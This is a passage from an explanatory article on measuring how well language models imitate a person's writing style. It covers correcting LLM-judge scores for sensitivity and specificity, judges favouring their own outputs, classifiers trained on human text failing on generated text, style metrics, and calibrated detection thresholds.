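true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

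Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, and labels 60% of the tweets as Obama's style, the true share is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 80%, where 0.2 is the judge's false positive rate. Out of 100 tweets, 80 are in his style, and the judge accepts 56 of those and 4 of the other 20, which adds up to the observed 60%.

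The uncorrected score is too low here, but it would be too high for a poor generator. If only 10% of the tweets were in Obama's style, the same judge would accept 25%. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out only when the true share is 40%. Uncorrected scores therefore make generators look more alike than they are. In this example, a real difference of 70 points shrinks to 35.

On short texts, sensitivity and specificity might both be as low as 0.55. The denominator is then 0.1, so a 3-point error in the observed share moves the estimate by 30 points. If the judge accepts 50% of the tweets, the estimate is 50%, but if it accepts 53%, the estimate is 80%. With a sample of 280 tweets, chance alone would produce an error of at least 3 points about a third of the time.

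Researchers also have to estimate the judge's error rates, which they do by having people label some of the texts. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

- p is the observed share among n outputs, and θ is the corrected share.
- q₁ is the sensitivity, which comes from m₁ texts that people labelled as having the style.
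- q₀ is the specificity, which comes from m₀ texts that people labelled as lacking it.

Suppose people label 100 texts of each kind, and the weak judge then scores an unlimited number of outputs. If the true share is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 35 points, which makes it almost worthless. If the people had graded 200 random outputs themselves, the standard error would have been 3.5 points.

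Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must score at least 85% on both before a fixed number of human labels is more useful for correcting the judge than for grading outputs directly. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

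The formula fails completely if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they do for a judge that guesses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes only that case, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also requires a judge to do better than guessing. GPT-4 usually got the labels backwards in the inverted Turing test, so it would not meet the second paper's requirement. The formula would still recover the true share from GPT-4's verdicts if its error rates were stable.

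### How a score can reward exaggeration

The correction treats each output as either having the target style or lacking it. Whether an imitation has Obama's style is hard to define, since he wrote none of the model's tweets. An evaluator can instead measure the judge's error rates on real tweets by Obama and by other people. The corrected score is then 100% if the judge accepts the imitations as often as Obama's real tweets, and 0% if it accepts them as often as other people's.

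The best possible classifier for Anna's and Ben's messages guesses at random on the messages that both of them write, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6. The table adds the correction and one new generator to the earlier example.

| What the generator sends | Share labelled "Anna" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Anna sends, in her proportions | 60% | 100% |
| Only rhymes | 100% | 300% |
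| Only shared messages | 50% | 50% |
| Everything Ben sends, in his proportions | 40% | 0% |
| 60% rhymes and 40% messages in capitals | 60% | 100% |

Training a model to maximise the uncorrected score would teach it to exaggerate. After the correction, a perfect imitation scores 100%, and a score well above that is a warning sign, like a score above 1 on *ExpressivityBench*.

Some researchers treat impossible values as noise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its judge had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, and the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the observed share was lower than that. This makes sense for a share, which can't be negative, but in a test of imitation, cutting a score of 300% to 100% would hide the exaggeration.

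The last row of the table shows that an imitation can be unfaithful even when its corrected score is exactly 100%. The generator in that row never sends an ordinary message like "On my way", and 40% of its messages are in a style that Anna never uses. These two faults cancel out in the average, but the spread of the classifier's scores would reveal them, because the classifier is unsure about 80% of Anna's real messages and none of the generator's. Milička and colleagues make a similar point about their own benchmark, where continuations much more uniform than human ones would also count as a failed simulation.

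### When error rates don't carry over

Correcting a score with error rates from human text works only if the classifier makes the same errors on generated text. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, tested how well classifiers trained on human text work on generated text, and the reverse. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and the Arabic-centred Jais, wrote English tweets expressing one of ten emotions and Arabic texts expressing one of five personality traits. Alsadhan told the models to match the median length of the human texts and not to use the name of the emotion or trait or its direct synonyms. Alsadhan then trained versions of BERT to identify the emotion or trait. The table gives their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

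| Training texts | Test texts | Emotion, English | Personality, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Human | AI | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| AI | Human | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| AI | AI | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Both | Human | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Both | AI | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The classifier trained on human emotions scored little better on the models' tweets than guessing would, which is roughly 0.10. A classifier trained on the models' tweets scored 0.77, so those tweets must have differed consistently from one emotion to another. An evaluator who relied on the first classifier would wrongly conclude that the models can hardly express emotion. When Alsadhan trained and tested on one model at a time, the score was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Llama.

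Some of the drop from 0.77 to 0.18 may come from the experiment's design. People who are sad can write "sad", but the models were not allowed to. The human examples also came from four collections, with irony and sarcasm each in its own collection, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the emotion. That would have helped it with other human texts but not with the models' tweets.

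In Arabic, the classifier trained on human texts did slightly better on AI texts than on human ones. This may be because the AI texts had stronger or more uniform signals of personality. But the two experiments differ in language, trait and text length, and the Arabic one had only 1,335 human texts, so comparing them doesn't show that classifiers trained on human texts work better on AI texts for personality than for emotion.

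A classifier that is nearly perfect on human writing may still be unreliable on a model's imitations. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) trained a simple classifier, which counts short sequences of characters, on texts by Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. It was 95% to 100% accurate on other human texts. Its accuracy on imitations depended on which model wrote them, and was at most 84% for Proust, 81% for Céline and 74% for Yourcenar. GPT's imitations had the lowest scores for all three authors. GPT may have been the worst imitator, or the classifier may have relied on details that GPT changes but readers wouldn't notice.

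Differences like this are especially damaging when researchers use one judge to compare two generators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows each method's result.

| Method | Gemma's lead, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma's lead, judged by Gemma 4 |
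|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the mistake much worse, and the 95% intervals excluded the true value. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 when Mistral Large graded Gemma's answers and 0.38 when it graded Qwen's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points.

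PPI++ starts with the share of correct answers in a sample that people have graded. It adjusts this share according to how the judge's scores on the sample differ from its scores on all the answers. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, and a useless judge leaves the share unchanged. PPI++ was the only method that showed Gemma ahead, though its estimate of the lead was about three times the true size.

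Lee and colleagues had better results with the formula on Chatbot Arena, where it reduced the bias for all six models they tested. Their human labels came from the same kind of comparisons as the ones they were scoring, so the error rates were likely to apply to both. Even so, their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

### When one model writes and grades

A judge may also favour its own writing, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one set of difficult requests, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%.

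The effect looks smaller in studies that separate it from quality. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma picked its own family's text 3.8 points more often than other judges picked that same text. Llama did so 2.6 points more often, and Qwen 2.8 points less often. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family even after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a bias towards their own answers in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B, so no single adjustment would suit every judge.

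Tests of style can have another problem even without favouritism. A model that exaggerates Trump's style would, as a judge, accept its own tweets as typical and reject his real "Thank you, Ohio!". Other models may have learned the same caricature, so a judge from another family could make the same mistake. Testing the judge on Trump's real tweets would reveal the problem as low sensitivity.

### Metrics for personal style

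*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* tested metrics that researchers use to decide whether a text sounds like a particular person. Each of its 636 test cases has a reference text and two candidates, and the metric must pick the candidate closer in style to the reference. In the easiest setting, one candidate is by the reference text's author and the other is by someone else in a different kind of writing, such as a news story instead of an email. In the next, the candidates still have different authors but are the same kind of writing. In the hardest, GPT-4o wrote both candidates from the same request but saw a sample of the author's writing for only one.

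| Metric | Different kind of writing | Same kind, different author | GPT-4o with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts shared word sequences | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| StyleDistance, a style embedding | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96% | 81% | 68% |
| Best weighted vote of several metrics | 97% | 80% | 69% |

Guessing would give 50%. The metrics did worst in the hardest setting, which is also the closest to their normal use. In that setting, GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU was within the margin of error, even though BLEU takes far less compute and isn't designed to measure style.

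The right answer is also less certain in that setting. The researchers count the candidate written with a sample as closer to the author's style, but GPT-4o may have ignored the sample or imitated it badly. In that case, a metric that picks the other candidate could be right. The 68% therefore reflects both the judge's errors and the generator's, as does any classifier score of generated text.

Small judges appeared to do far worse than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 28% over the three settings because it could also answer "Both" or "None", which always counted as wrong. In a follow-up test, it averaged 38% with the original prompt and 51% when it had to choose one of the two candidates, which is about the same as guessing. Using a program to search for better prompts didn't raise the average above 51%.

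The forced choice made the score easier to interpret, because 51% is clearly the result of guessing. In a real evaluation, though, a judge that couldn't tell would have to pick one of the texts arbitrarily. A better design might force a choice when testing the judge and let the judge abstain when scoring outputs.

The shortest texts, Reddit posts averaging about 38 words, were the hardest. In the setting with GPT-4o's texts, even the best weighted vote was only 54% accurate on them. In the other settings, the vote did not significantly improve on GPT-4.1 alone. Voting helped more among weaker metrics. A combination without any language-model judge averaged 78%, compared with 73% for BLEU, its best single metric. The 78% may be slightly high because the researchers weighted each metric by its accuracy on the same test.

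People had trouble with the task too. When three annotators compared GPT-4o's two versions, their agreement was 0.78 on which covered the content better but 0.64 on which matched the author's style. They often answered that both did. In the few cases where annotators made a clear choice, the metrics agreed with them hardly more than by chance. BLEU and StyleDistance both scored 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A metric can therefore identify authors fairly well and still be a poor predictor of which imitation readers would find closer.

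### Multiple choice and answer matching

Replacing a writing task with a multiple-choice test avoids grading free text, but the test measures recognition instead of generation. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compares both methods with answer matching, in which a model answers without seeing any options and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer.

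The researchers measured how well each method agreed with the correct grades for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard maths problems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because Qwen picked the right option on problems it couldn't solve without the options. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 as a judge without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters, which also had the reference answer, scored 0.97. Giving the grader the answer therefore mattered far more than using a larger model.

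The method also changed how models ranked on two sets of difficult exam questions. Several commercial chat models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose when they had to write their answers, while some open models fell sharply. On one of the sets, accuracy dropped by more than 20 points across models.

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, are more positive about multiple choice. They tested eight small base models on maths, trivia, reading and programming at several points in training. Scores on multiple-choice versions of the tasks rose and fell with scores on the written versions, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 within each model, and mostly ranked the models in a similar order. The multiple-choice versions also took much less time to run.

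Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because almost any two skills improve together as a model trains. In maths, the multiple-choice score rose early and then levelled off, so it did not reflect the late jump in the models' ability to write solutions. Multiple choice may be good enough to check that training is going well but still misrank finished models of similar quality. Hangya and colleagues advise against altogether dropping tests in which the model writes its answers.

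Answer matching can't grade style directly, because it needs a question with one correct answer, and a good imitation of Obama need not resemble any particular tweet of his. Even with exam questions, the researchers had to discard more than half because they were too vague without the options or had several right answers. The method could improve tests of recognition, though. An evaluator could show a model a tweet, ask who wrote it, and match the reply to the real author, without listing any names that the model could rule out.

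### Making the scores more reliable

An evaluator can first use the classifier to score real texts of the same length and genre as the imitations, some by the target author and some by others. A good imitation should score higher than the other authors' texts and about as high as the target author's.

Human texts are also a useful baseline for measuring copying. To check for memorisation, Wang and colleagues, who trained models for both imitation and attribution, measured how many word sequences their models' outputs shared with the author's texts. But less overlap isn't always better. When Gupta and Ishihara told models not to reuse phrases from the samples, most models repeated less from the samples than the reviewers repeated across their own texts.

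Each length also needs its own cut-off, because a cut-off from long texts gives the wrong false-positive rate on short ones. *How Short Is Too Short?* sets one by comparing a text's score with those of human texts of similar length:

p = (1 + number of human texts that score at least as high) / (number of human texts + 1).

The detector flags the text if p is 0.05 or less. Over 300 random divisions of the data, this kept the average false-positive rate within 0.1 percentage points of 5% for every detector and length. But the comparison texts must be the same kind of writing as the text being tested. At 50 tokens, the cut-off for the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and only 0.8% of news stories.

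A correct false-positive rate doesn't make a detector useful, so the same researchers add an "insufficient evidence" result. The detector returns it for every text of a given length if it can't plausibly catch a required share of machine texts at that length. With a required share of 80%, none of their detectors would have classified texts of up to 200 tokens. With 50%, only Binoculars would have, and only at 200 tokens. Whether a text is classified depends on its length and not its score, so the false-positive rate stays correct for the texts that are classified.

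Evaluators who can't reliably judge single tweets can pool many from one source. If a judge is right about each tweet 55% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict on 101 tweets is right about 84% of the time. This verdict applies only to the collection, so it doesn't show what share of the tweets succeeded. Pooling also makes a systematic error worse. If the judge misreads the model's habits and is right only 45% of the time, the majority verdict is wrong about 84% of the time.

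Using a grader from a different model family reduces the risk of self-preference, and using several from different families reduces it further. Graders with different brand names aren't necessarily independent, though. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders favour other models that behave like them.

Finally, people should label a random sample of each generator's outputs. Testing a judge on human-written texts can't show how often it errs on generated ones, and Fiedler's results show that these errors can differ between generators. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ between models. For style, several people should label each text, because even careful readers often disagree.

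A human check also measures whether a text convinces readers, which a classifier doesn't measure. Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text that fails authorship verification might still fool human readers. If the aim is to write birthday messages that sound like Anna, her friends are better judges than a forensic classifier, but a forensic examiner still needs the classifier's error rates.
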